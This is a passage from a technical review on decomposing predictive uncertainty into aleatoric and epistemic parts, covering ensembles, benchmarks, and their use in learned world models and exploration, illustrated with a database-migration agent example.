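The migration agent can list its candidates because it knows which setting matters. For a neural network, the candidates are usually versions of the network with different parameter values. In principle, Bayes' rule gives every possible set of parameters a probability given the training data (the posterior distribution), and the predictor can draw a few sets at random from that distribution. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the parameters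 that training found. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network for each prediction. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting values. *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators* (Jain and Bates, 2025) avoids the posterior and bases its measure on the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples the data.

The entropy split is an old identity from information theory. Houlsby and colleagues (2011) used it to choose which examples a learner should ask people to label, picking those whose labels would be most informative about the model. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that this purpose differs slightly from measuring uncertainty about an outcome. Gal (2016) wrote total uncertainty as a sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts, and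 Gal and colleagues (2017) connected that sum to the entropy formula. Kendall and Gal (2017) discussed the two kinds in computer vision, and Depeweg and colleagues (2018) covered both the entropy split and the variance split. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls the entropy approach arguably the most common of its type. *Position* (2025) counts almost 40,000 citations in total for the most prominent recent papers that propose ways of separating the two kinds.

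The identities hold for any set of candidates, including a badly chosen one. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, observe that routine choices such as the learning rate and batch size affect how much the members of an ensemble disagree, and that engineers usually make those choices without considering disagreement. Some experts recommend training each member on a different random resample of the data, which should increase disagreement, while others recommend training every member on all of the data. These choices can therefore change the estimate of epistemic uncertainty even when knowledge about the task stays the same.

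The candidates must also differ about the fact the agent is missing. Suppose an engineer trains ten networks on records of thousands of past migrations, but the records omit the database setting. Every network would learn that about 20% of scripts fail, so they would agree almost perfectly. The split would then label Case B aleatoric, even though the agent can look up the setting. The agent can get the last row of the table only if its candidates differ about the setting.

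### A belief divided between "never" and "always"

Even with the right candidates, researchers dispute whether mutual information should be called "epistemic uncertainty". For example, an agent that has never worked with a certain type of database might be sure that the script either never fails there or always fails, and consider both equally likely. A second agent might have no idea how often the script fails and treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Both forecast a 50% chance of failure, so each has a total entropy of one bit. Under the split, the first agent's uncertainty is entirely epistemic, while the second agent's is 0.28 bits epistemic and 0.72 bits aleatoric.

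Wimmer and colleagues think this is backwards. They expect the second agent to have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, because its belief is a standard way to represent complete ignorance, whereas the first agent has already ruled out every rate except two. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. They also note that it changes when a belief merely shifts. If the agent knows only that the failure rate is between 30% and 70%, the mutual information is 0.04 bits, but for the equally wide range from 60% to 100%, it is 0.07 bits.

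Andreas Kirsch (2021) had taken the other view in earlier working notes, that epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among the members of an ensemble. The two sides have since argued about the example on Twitter, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*. That post presents the dispute as being over whether epistemic uncertainty is maximal or minimal in the example. If it depends on how many models are left, an agent with only two left should have almost none.

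This overstates what Wimmer and colleagues argue. They write only that the learner "undoubtedly knows more than nothing", and their formal requirements don't imply that its uncertainty should be close to zero. One requirement is that a uniform belief has the highest epistemic uncertainty. Another is that spreading a belief outward, while keeping its mean, never lowers that uncertainty. The never-or-always belief is the uniform belief spread outward as far as possible, so under these two requirements both beliefs have the maximum uncertainty. A stricter version of the second requirement, in which spreading always raises the uncertainty, contradicts the first. Wimmer and colleagues also list mutual information as violating the second requirement, but it satisfies it, because spreading a belief outward doesn't change the total entropy and lowers the average entropy of the candidates, which raises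 the mutual information.

The disagreement view gives the more useful ranking for an agent deciding whether to check. Suppose again that a successful run gains 10 points and a failed one loses 20. With a 50% chance of failure, neither agent would run the script without checking. The first agent has a 50% chance of learning that the script always works, so finding out the true failure rate is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ points to it. The second agent would run the script only if the failure rate were below one in three, so the same information is worth about 1.7 points to it. Whatever the payoffs, the information is worth at least as much to the first agent as to the second, because spreading a belief outward around the same mean never lowers the value of learning the true rate. Wimmer and colleagues are right that mutual information doesn't measure how little an agent knows, but an agent choosing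 what to look up needs to know how much the answer could matter.

All this assumes that the agent has good reason to believe "never or always". Ensembles of neural networks often produce that pattern without good reason. Heiss and colleagues explain that in common types of network, the scores behind the probabilities keep growing roughly linearly as inputs move away from the training data. Far from the data, each member is therefore almost certain of some answer, and different members may be certain of different answers. Their certainty isn't evidence that chance plays no part. Heiss and colleagues suggest treating any mutual information above the value for a uniform belief as simply "high" and giving little weight to the exact amount.

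Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, produced the pattern deliberately. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three groups, then showed them zeros, which the networks had never seen. In one version of the training data, the color of the whole image indicated its group, so the networks could use color as a shortcut and ignore the shape. When the shortcut was strong enough, the ensembles gave near-maximal mutual information and almost no aleatoric uncertainty for most of the zeros. Ensembles trained without colors gave a wide mixture of values for both, and fully disagreed on only a few zeros. The zeros were equally unfamiliar in both versions, so the size of the epistemic estimate reflected flaws in the training data as much as how unfamiliar the images were.

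### Estimates of what more data would do

People often read the split as a forecast that enough data would remove the epistemic part and leave the aleatoric part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the two numbers are only estimates of what unlimited data would do, assuming that the predictor updates by Bayes' rule and that unlimited data would single out one candidate. The average entropy of the candidates is then the predictor's best estimate, in squared error, of the entropy that would remain, and the mutual information is its best estimate of the reduction. Both estimates depend on the predictor's current beliefs and can be far off.

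In the third row of the table, the predicted remaining entropy is 0.374 bits, but neither candidate has that entropy. If the setting is right, the agent will end up with a failure chance of 5% and an entropy of 0.286 bits. If the setting is wrong, the failure chance will be 80% and the entropy 0.722 bits, the same as at the start. Resolving the "reducible" part then doesn't lower the entropy, although the agent has learned that it shouldn't run the script. The 0.374 figure is correct only on average over the two possibilities, and even that depends on the weights. If the script really fails half the time because of something the agent hasn't thought of, enough data will raise the entropy to a full bit.

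The paper tests the guesses on very simple models that can apply Bayes' rule exactly and are certain to converge to the truth eventually. The guesses were poor with little data, because the models could not yet simulate future data, but improved as data accumulated. In some earlier experiments with small datasets, including one by Wimmer and colleagues, assuming that all of the uncertainty was reducible would have been more accurate than the guesses.

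Wimmer and colleagues also explain why the aleatoric number is hard to trust early on. A learner that has seen no data doesn't know how random the outcomes are, so its estimate of that randomness comes from the same ignorance that the epistemic number is supposed to capture. An ideal measure would then put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two were on the same scale, and the aleatoric and epistemic parts had to add up to the total, the aleatoric part would be zero, even for a coin toss. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty can at best be a lower bound on the true randomness.

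They then trained two kinds of classifier on two collections of images, using from 1% to 100% of the available data. In three of the four cases, the aleatoric estimate began high and fell as the data increased, when it should have climbed to its true level. In another test, the classifiers learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then saw the same irregular polygons. Both became more uncertain, as they should, but the way the increase was split depended on the method. A Laplace approximation put nearly all of it into the epistemic part, while a deep ensemble divided it between the epistemic and aleatoric parts.

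Mutual information still works well for its original purpose, choosing what to learn from next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which learners that chose their next training example by mutual information did better than learners that used total entropy, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. The paper's explanation is that mutual information estimates both this long-run reduction and how much the next observation will reveal about the learner's parameters, and it estimates the second more accurately. An agent deciding what to check next mostly needs the second quantity, so the criticism matters less for that decision than for claims about which uncertainty will never go away.

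### Do the two numbers move separately?

If the two numbers measure different things, some predictions should have a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic one, and others the reverse. Kendall and Gal expected inputs unlike the training data to raise only the epistemic estimate, but later measurements mostly contradict this.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the largest of these tests. The researchers reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty and used each to train standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Twelve of the methods produce a set or distribution of candidate predictions, from which the entropy formula can compute separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 when they rank the images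 identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories.

Some of this correlation is real, because photographs that people find ambiguous are also rarer in ImageNet. A classifier has trained on fewer of them, so its epistemic uncertainty about them should be higher. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation using a related formula, the Bregman decomposition. They compared the classifiers' epistemic estimates with how much people disagreed when labelling the same images, and never found a correlation above 0.45. The split therefore seems to add a good deal of correlation that isn't in the data.

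They did find one pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric estimate was the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. The epistemic estimate was calculated separately with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. This method was the best at recognising images that the researchers had corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage, and its estimates were unrelated to human disagreement. However, it had been trained on corruptions of exactly the type and severity used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

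These results come from two photo-classification datasets and from networks fully trained on plenty of data. Human disagreement is also an imperfect standard for randomness, since people can disagree because some of them don't know the answer. Still, the correlations are high enough to be a problem for an agent that looks something up when the epistemic number is high and abstains when the aleatoric number is high. If both numbers are high for the same actions, the agent has contradictory instructions for those actions and none for the others.

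The aleatoric estimate can also fail by staying constant. ICLR Blogposts cite Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), who found aleatoric estimates unreliable away from the training data, especially for regression, in which a model predicts a number. The regression models tended to give the same aleatoric variance everywhere. According to the post, image classifiers instead spread their probabilities more evenly over the categories when an image is unfamiliar, which raises the aleatoric estimate. Both failures occur because a network learns how noisy the outcomes are from its training data, so where it has no data, both its prediction and its noise estimate are guesses.

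### What a small ensemble cannot express

A deep ensemble typically has only five or ten members, because each one takes as much compute to train as a whole network. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble can't produce certain pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values, whatever its members predict.

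In Case B, for example, the ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty is zero only if every member is certain, some that the script will work and the rest that it will fail. If the members have equal weight, the forecast can then be exactly 20% only when one member in five predicts failure, so the size of the ensemble must be a multiple of five. With four members, aleatoric uncertainty is lowest when three predict certain success and one predicts an 80% chance of failure. Then 0.18 of the 0.722 bits count as aleatoric, although Case B has no randomness. With two members, the epistemic share can't exceed a third.

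The restriction is tightest for confident forecasts. Suppose an ensemble of five predicts a 1% chance of failure on average. The epistemic share of its entropy is highest, at 29%, when four members predict a 0% chance and the fifth predicts 5%. The agent might know that the whole risk comes from one setting it could read, but the ensemble could not represent that. An ensemble of 100 could, with one member predicting certain failure and the other 99 predicting certain success.

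Christensen and colleagues prove where the boundary lies for two possible outcomes and offer a conjecture, supported by their simulations, for more than two. Aleatoric values along the boundary never exceed $1/N$ bits for an ensemble of $N$ members, so the forbidden region shrinks as the ensemble grows.

A small ensemble also underestimates disagreement on average. Suppose each of five members independently represents one of the possible settings in Case B, with a 20% chance of getting the bad one. About a third of such ensembles will have no member with the bad setting, and will predict that the script is certain to work. Averaged over all possible ensembles, the epistemic estimate is 0.55 bits instead of 0.722. Christensen and colleagues correct for this with the jackknife, which leaves out each member in turn to see how the estimate depends on ensemble size. The correction is approximate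 and can still fail for very small ensembles.

They also trained ensembles of image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters per network. Both estimates fell as the networks grew, which makes sense because accuracy improved. But the epistemic estimate fell faster and made up only about 20% of the total in the largest networks. Other researchers have called this effect epistemic collapse. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, and confident predictions lie near the boundary, where the aleatoric part must be larger. Adding more networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share.

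Christensen and colleagues think the boundary is only one of the causes. They also cite a suggestion by Kirsch (2025) that a large network itself behaves like an ensemble, averaging over many smaller predictors inside it, which leaves less for separate networks to disagree about. Either way, a low epistemic estimate from a few large networks is weak evidence that there is little left to learn. The networks might also agree because they have all made the same mistake, and no formula based on their disagreement could detect that.

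### Methods that report a separation

Two papers from 2026 report more success, and both give the estimator information that the plain split doesn't use. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, adjusts a trained ensemble with two numbers. The first makes every member more or less confident. The second moves the members' scores further apart or closer together without changing their average. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the lowest logarithmic loss on a set of examples with known answers.

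Heiss and colleagues tested the split on six text-classification tasks, using language models of up to 770 million parameters that other researchers had already trained for the tasks. They compared models trained on 10% of the data with models trained on all of it. If the two numbers measure what their labels suggest, more data should lower only the epistemic one. With ensembles of 50 members, the epistemic estimate fell substantially on all six tasks, and with ensembles of five it fell on five of them. The aleatoric estimate did not consistently fall. Wimmer and colleagues had looked for this pattern and mostly didn't find it.

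JUCAL needs only ordinary examples with correct answers, though Heiss and colleagues used rather large sets of them. Its objective rewards good forecasts and doesn't directly reward separating the two parts of uncertainty, so the test with more data is the main evidence that the parts are meaningful. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that no such method can adjust one part in complete isolation. For instance, when the overall forecast is already as uncertain as it can be, raising one part must lower the other.

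*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) derives the two estimates from different sources. The system first judges a text on a few concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, then uses those judgements to reach its answer. Five small prediction modules judge each concept, and the variance among their predictions is the epistemic estimate. A sixth module, trained to predict how much people disagreed about the concept in that text, produces the aleatoric estimate.

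On a set of restaurant reviews, the researchers compared the aleatoric estimate with how often people had answered "unknown" when asked about a concept. The rank correlation was 0.785, against 0.356 for the best standard method. Most of the gain depended on the disagreement labels. The correlation fell to 0.523 when the researchers trained the sixth module without them, and to 0.356 when they removed the module. The method did less well on other texts. On a collection of comments labelled with 28 emotions, the correlation was about 0.2 even with the disagreement labels.

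The epistemic estimate was weaker. Its correlation with the system's mistakes on the reviews was about 0.29, compared with 0.19 for a similar ensemble without the extra module. A modest correlation is unsurprising, since some mistakes come from ambiguous texts. But it means that the system succeeds mainly at predicting human disagreement, which the sixth module was trained to do.

Researchers can get disagreement labels by asking five people about the same review. But an agent that migrates a database only one time sees a single outcome, so it would need another source of repeated answers to train this kind of module.

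## What happens when learned world models use the split?

A robot in a simulator can try thousands of actions and record what each one did, while a migration agent may see only one outcome. Engineers have therefore used the split longest in learned dynamics models, networks that predict the next state from the current state and an action. An agent can use such a model to compare plans, and also to generate imaginary trajectories for training a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

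### One ensemble, two kinds of variance

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced a design called PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"). Each network in PETS outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every number that describes the next state. If the true value turns out to be $s'$, training penalises the network by

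$$\frac{(\mu - s')^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2 .$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for errors in the first term but increases the second term. The total penalty is lowest when the variance equals the network's average squared error in situations of that kind. If the predicted mean is as accurate as possible, the remaining error is due to randomness, so the variance represents aleatoric uncertainty.

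PETS estimates epistemic uncertainty by training five such networks, each on its own random resample of the data, so they should disagree most where there is little data. To evaluate a plan, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state and assigns a network to each. That network draws a random next state, then another, until the plan ends. If each copy keeps the same network throughout, the variance splits into an aleatoric part, which is the spread among copies that share a network, and an epistemic part, which is the spread between the networks' averages. The planner picks the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over all the copies, takes the first action, and then plans again.

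Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated control tasks. In one, which involved making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as one leading method that learns no model of the environment, and 1/125 as much as another. They also tested versions without the ensemble, the variance outputs, or both. Ensembles with variance outputs did best on every task except the simplest, and a single network without a variance output did worst. Between them, a single network with a variance output ranked slightly above an ensemble without one.

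The simulated physics in these tasks has no built-in randomness, so that ranking is odd if the variance output measures only chance. The output probably reflected how poorly the network fitted different situations. Chua and colleagues also warn that the output's values are arbitrary for inputs unlike the training data.

PETS shows that representing both kinds of uncertainty helps, but not that distinguishing them does. Its planner averages rewards over all the copies, so a 20% risk from noise and a 20% risk from ignorance count the same. Chua and colleagues expected the separate estimate of ignorance to be useful for exploration, but left that for later work.

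### Separate penalties for noise and ignorance

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) had already used the two parts for different purposes. Its network takes an extra random input, redrawn for each prediction, that represents all unobserved influences on the outcome. A probability distribution over the network's weights represents ignorance. Redrawing the random input with the weights fixed shows how much the outcome varies by chance, while redrawing the weights shows how much the average outcome depends on which weights are right.

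The researchers first used the split to choose data. In three small problems, a learner picked new examples for 150 rounds by either total or epistemic uncertainty. The researchers then measured the average log-probability the learner gave to new outcomes, where higher is better. In a simulated system that throws the agent back to the start when it crosses one edge, choosing by epistemic uncertainty scored 1.18, against 0.57 for total uncertainty. In a problem where the amount of noise varied, the scores were −1.79 and −1.92, respectively. In the third problem, the scores were almost equal because the two measures behaved similarly.

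The second use was control, with a fixed set of records from a system that was already running. The policy had to minimise its expected total cost $C$ plus a penalty at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \sum_t \sqrt{\beta^2 V^{\text{epi}}_t + \gamma^2 V^{\text{ale}}_t} .$$

Here $V^{\text{epi}}_t$ and $V^{\text{ale}}_t$ are the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the variance of the cost at step $t$. The user chooses $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the weights on ignorance and noise.

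The migration script gains 10 points or loses 20, with a standard deviation of 12 points in both cases. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, running the script scores 4 points in Case A and $4 - 6 = -2$ in Case B, so the agent runs it only in Case A. If the two weights are swapped, the agent runs it only in Case B.

The epistemic penalty has a justification that the aleatoric one lacks. If the true network is drawn from the model's distribution over possible networks, then $V^{\text{epi}}_t$ equals the expected squared gap between the predicted cost and the true average cost. Under that assumption, penalising it steers the policy towards situations where the model should be accurate.

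Depeweg and colleagues measured the actual cost of each policy and how far it was from the predicted cost. On a simulator of an industrial plant, the best trade-offs between the two came from penalising ignorance alone, and adding a noise penalty made them worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best trade-offs came from policies with a strong noise penalty, because turbulence has a large effect on the average cost in the noisiest states. The split was useful on both simulators, but an engineer would have to choose the weights for each system.

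### The noisy television

To make an agent explore, researchers often reward it for finding things out. The simplest reward is prediction error, which should be high in unfamiliar places and fall as the model learns. This reward fails when something in the environment is random. If the reward is surprise, measured as $-\log_2$ of the probability the model assigned to the outcome, the unreliable script in Case A gives an average of 0.722 bits per run, no matter how often the agent runs it. The script in Case B gives the same average on the first run and nothing afterwards. An agent that maximised this reward would keep running the Case A script although it had nothing left to learn from it.

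Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television that shows unpredictable pictures. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991. As a remedy, he proposed that same year to reward decreases in the error instead.

Yuri Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tried two types of agent, both rewarded for prediction error. One predicted features computed by a fixed random network, and the other predicted features from a network trained to infer which action the agent had taken between two observations. The second method is meant to filter out anything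 the agent can't influence, such as leaves moving in the wind, but it doesn't filter out the television because the agent can change the picture. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

An agent can avoid the trap by counting visits, since a television it has watched a thousand times is no longer new. *How to Stay Curious* reports that a method using counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. Exact counts are impractical when almost every camera image is different, so other methods estimate how common a state is.

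In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) rewarded an agent for disagreement among the predictions of an ensemble of networks. If several networks predict the average outcome of a random event, their predictions converge as data accumulates, even though none can predict the next outcome. For a script that fails 20% of the time, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of 0.16, however many runs the networks have seen. If each network estimates the failure rate from its own resample of 100 runs, the variance among the estimates is only about 0.0016, and it shrinks as they see more runs. The reward for watching the television fades for the same reason.

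This remedy depends on what the networks can represent. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the environment can also make outcomes unpredictable, and can keep an agent stuck just as real randomness can. Rewarding disagreement would get the agent unstuck in those cases too, because networks with the same limitations tend to agree. But the agent would then move on from something that a better model could have learned.

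### Seeking ignorance or avoiding it

A learner that can explore should go where its model lacks knowledge, but one with only a fixed dataset should usually avoid those areas, because it can't collect the missing data and will discover a mistake only when the policy is running. In *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models*, Zhang and Cui (2026) write that model-based learning systems either penalise epistemic uncertainty or seek it out, while policies have to be robust to aleatoric uncertainty.

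The main reason to penalise ignorance is that a planner favours plans whose value the model overestimates, as with the ten candidate scripts, and the largest overestimates tend to be for unfamiliar plans. For example, a planner might compare 100 plans that are all worth nothing, using a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for the 50 familiar plans and 5 points for the 50 unfamiliar ones. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be about 2 points among the familiar plans and about 11 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan. Randomness doesn't cause this problem when the model has the right odds, because the expected value already averages over it. An agent that updated its beliefs perfectly wouldn't need a penalty for ignorance either, because it would already have corrected the overestimates,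 but neural networks don't reliably do this.

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, subtracts a penalty from every reward $r$ that the model imagines:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a) ,$$

where $u$ estimates how uncertain the model is about taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, uses ensemble disagreement to stop an imagined trajectory when it enters unfamiliar territory. Wang and colleagues use MOPO as their representative defence against errors in learned dynamics. The idea has since reached physical machines. Zhang and Cui cite work by Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) that penalised an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty when training real robots from fixed data.

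The original systems are now mostly of historical interest, but models that predict physical quantities such as joint angles still typically use ensembles like those in PETS. Many newer models instead compress camera images into a latent state, a learned list of numbers, and predict how that state will change. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uncertainty signals in current world models into three groups. The first is the spread of a single model's prediction. The second comes from an add-on that measures how far the current state is from the training data, and this measure usually doesn't depend on the action. The third is disagreement among several models, which one system, Plan2Explore, uses as its reward for exploring.

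Zhang and Cui propose that a robot predicting how a nearby person will move should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. If the camera sees a limb poorly, the robot would give that frame less weight. If the person's pose is unlike the training images, it could switch from a predictor based on the physics of the last few frames to one that learned typical movements. They haven't tested the combination. However, their pose estimator's average error is 70 mm on the images it flags as unfamiliar and 56 mm overall, which is some reason to think the unfamiliarity signal is useful.

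### Disagreement that fades while the error grows

A model that predicts a long trajectory uses each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. An ensemble can indicate whether the next step is familiar, given the current predicted state, but not whether the agent would really have reached that state.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested how much this matters in two versions of the latent model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from imagined trajectories. They trained each version five times on each of four simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a body walk. Five extra networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement measured epistemic uncertainty. For each trained model, they took the ten starting points with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, and generated ten imagined trajectories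 of 50 steps from each point. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the imagined ones.

The error grew along the imagined trajectories from both familiar and unfamiliar starting points. Disagreement stayed low from the familiar ones, while from the unfamiliar ones it began high but quickly fell to the same low level. Some fall was expected, because the researchers had picked the unfamiliar starting points for their extreme disagreement. But that selection can't explain why disagreement then stayed low while the predictions got worse.

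Berger and colleagues think that the latent model pulls imagined trajectories back towards states that were common in training. In a PETS-style model of joint positions, an early error tends to push the prediction into unfamiliar states, where the networks disagree and the error remains detectable. In the latent model, the imagined body soon returns to a familiar stride that the real body isn't in. This explanation is less well supported than the failure itself. It rests on two-dimensional plots of selected trajectories, and Berger and colleagues call those results observations rather than definitive findings.

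The failure also makes the model too optimistic. The model systematically predicted more reward for imagined trajectories than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because the agent was doing well in the states most common in training. A penalty like MOPO's would not correct this if it used the same disagreement, which is small by then. When the model could update its state from real observations at each step, its reward predictions were accurate, so frequent observation helps here as well. Berger and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone can solve the problem, and suggest changing how the latent model represents the dynamics.

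### Counting the evidence behind a prediction

Wen and colleagues try to fix both this problem and a more basic one, which is that a prediction alone doesn't show how much experience it is based on. Their Lucid World Model therefore keeps a separate measure of the evidence.

Many current world models describe the latent state with a set of variables, each of which takes one of $K$ values. The network produces a score for every value and converts the scores into probabilities, which discards their overall size. The Lucid World Model converts them instead into non-negative amounts of evidence $e_1, \ldots, e_K$. With total evidence $S$ and a constant $W$, usually 2, the *doubt* is

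$$u = \frac{W}{W + S} ,$$

and the probability of value $i$ is $(1-u)\, e_i/S + u/K$. For example, evidence of 6, 2 and 0 for three values gives a doubt of 0.2 and probabilities of about 67%, 27% and 7%. A total of 198 could support exactly the same probabilities with a doubt of 0.01.

Ordinary training doesn't favour any of these totals, because it rewards only accurate probabilities. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes all evidence towards zero. Transitions that the agent has experienced keep some evidence because predicting them well requires it. Elsewhere, the evidence should fall towards zero.

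The researchers tested the doubt on four existing world models. In one test, an agent explored a maze with a sealed room, which the researchers then opened. They measured how often the doubt was higher for a view of the new room than for a view of the old maze; chance would give 50%. It was higher between 77% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. The entropy of the prediction was higher for the new room 31% to 40% of the time on three of the models, which is below chance, and 75% of the time on the fourth. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the ordinary models made sharp predictions about it. For one of the four models, the researchers also tried an ensemble of three separately trained models, which scored 21%.

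Another test replaced the actions in imagined trajectories with random ones and compared each uncertainty measure with its value under the agent's normal actions. The doubt rose by a larger factor than any other measure in all 16 combinations of model and task, with increases ranging from 1.15 times to more than 5 times. This comparison is less convincing, since a measure with a high starting value can detect the change well and still rise by only a small factor. Prediction-based measures sometimes detected the change too. On one model, entropy more than doubled in three of the four tasks.

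The Lucid World Model also accumulates doubt along the trajectory, which addresses the problem in *Biased Dreams*. It converts the doubt $u$ at each step into a trust of nearly $1 - u$ and multiplies these values along the trajectory. If steps 3 and 4 each have a doubt of 0.4 and all the others are familiar, trust falls to 0.61 and then 0.37, and stays at 0.37 however familiar the later states look. The agent gives less weight to imagined rewards that come after a doubtful step. But much of the benefit may come from simply giving less weight to distant predictions. Discarding the latest imagined steps worked about as well as discarding the least trusted fifth. Discarding by trust did better only in comparisons between steps at the same depth, where it removed up to 23% of the error.

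The most striking benefit of an agent acting on its doubt comes from a single pair of runs in a maze with a repainted dead end, where the agent reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. In Crafter, an open-world survival game, choosing among imagined futures by how much the agent trusted each one lowered deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per thousand steps.

However, doubt reflects randomness as well as ignorance. Wen and colleagues analyse an idealised form of training in which every combination of state and action has its own evidence. The doubt then ends up equal to $K$ times the probability of the least likely value. For a script that succeeds or fails, $K$ is 2, so any 20% forecast of failure would come with a doubt of 0.4. An agent that had watched ten thousand runs with random timeouts would report as much doubt as one that made the same forecast without ever checking the setting. For a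 fair coin, the doubt would stay at its maximum of 1 however many flips the agent saw.

In that idealised case, the doubt can be computed from the prediction. The method works by making the prediction flatter where experience is missing. The confusion with randomness should matter less in the tested models, whose variables have 16 or 32 possible values. Random outcomes rarely cover all of these values, and if some value never occurs, the doubt can fall with experience roughly as a count-based measure would. But the experiments show only that the doubt responds to novelty, not that it is unaffected by noise, because none of them compares an unfamiliar event with a familiar random one.

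### Samples from a single model

Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, take almost the opposite approach and use the spread of one model's predictions as a reason to explore. Their example is a robot that has to find the fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen. A model that predicts only one future may place the fridge where it stood in the training kitchens. EpicWorldModel turns random numbers, or "seeds", into different possible futures, so that some show a fridge on the left and others on the right. The planner prefers actions that lead close to the goal, and adds a bonus in proportion to $U$, the variance among the sampled futures:

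$$\text{score} = -(\text{average distance to the goal}) + \beta\, U .$$

Feng and colleagues justify the bonus by treating each seed as a possible world. Once the seed is fixed, the model's prediction is certain, so the mutual information between seed and future equals the entire entropy of the prediction. Under the entropy split, this makes all uncertainty epistemic by definition. A model trained on Case A would predict success for four-fifths of its seeds and failure for the rest, and so would a model trained on Case B without the setting. The variance would be 0.16 for both models.

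A seed also isn't a fact that the agent can learn and reuse. When the robot finds the fridge on the left, the fridge stays there. When a script times out, the agent could work out which seeds would have produced a timeout, but that wouldn't help it predict the next run. The spread can be too small as well as too large, because a single model may produce nearly identical futures in a situation it has never encountered, as the ordinary models did in the maze with the newly opened room.

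The argument from partial observability does support the bonus under narrower conditions. If the surroundings are hidden but fixed, the training data covers the possibilities, and some action will reveal the truth, then the sampled futures differ because the robot hasn't looked yet, just as it might not have read a database setting. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* names partial observability as a cause of the noisy TV problem. The two claims are compatible because hidden facts are worth exploring if the agent can uncover and remember them, and otherwise behave like noise. Memory could be a weak point for EpicWorldModel, which received only three past frames in the kitchen tests. A robot that looked into a corner and turned away might become uncertain about the corner again.

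The kitchen tests separate the effect of the bonus from that of predicting several futures. Over 60 attempts with each method, a model that predicted a single future reached the goal 45% of the time, or 58% when it could evaluate about three times as many plans. EpicWorldModel succeeded in 72% of attempts without the bonus and 80% with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting several futures, much as PETS gained from a well-calibrated overall forecast.

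The bonus seemed to help most when the goal was mostly hidden. When less than half of the goal was visible at the start, successes rose from 1 to 5 out of 6 attempts, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. When the goal was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. In a large maze, the bonus added 6 or 7 percentage points in one set of comparisons. In another set, which varied the number of sampled futures, its effect ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7.

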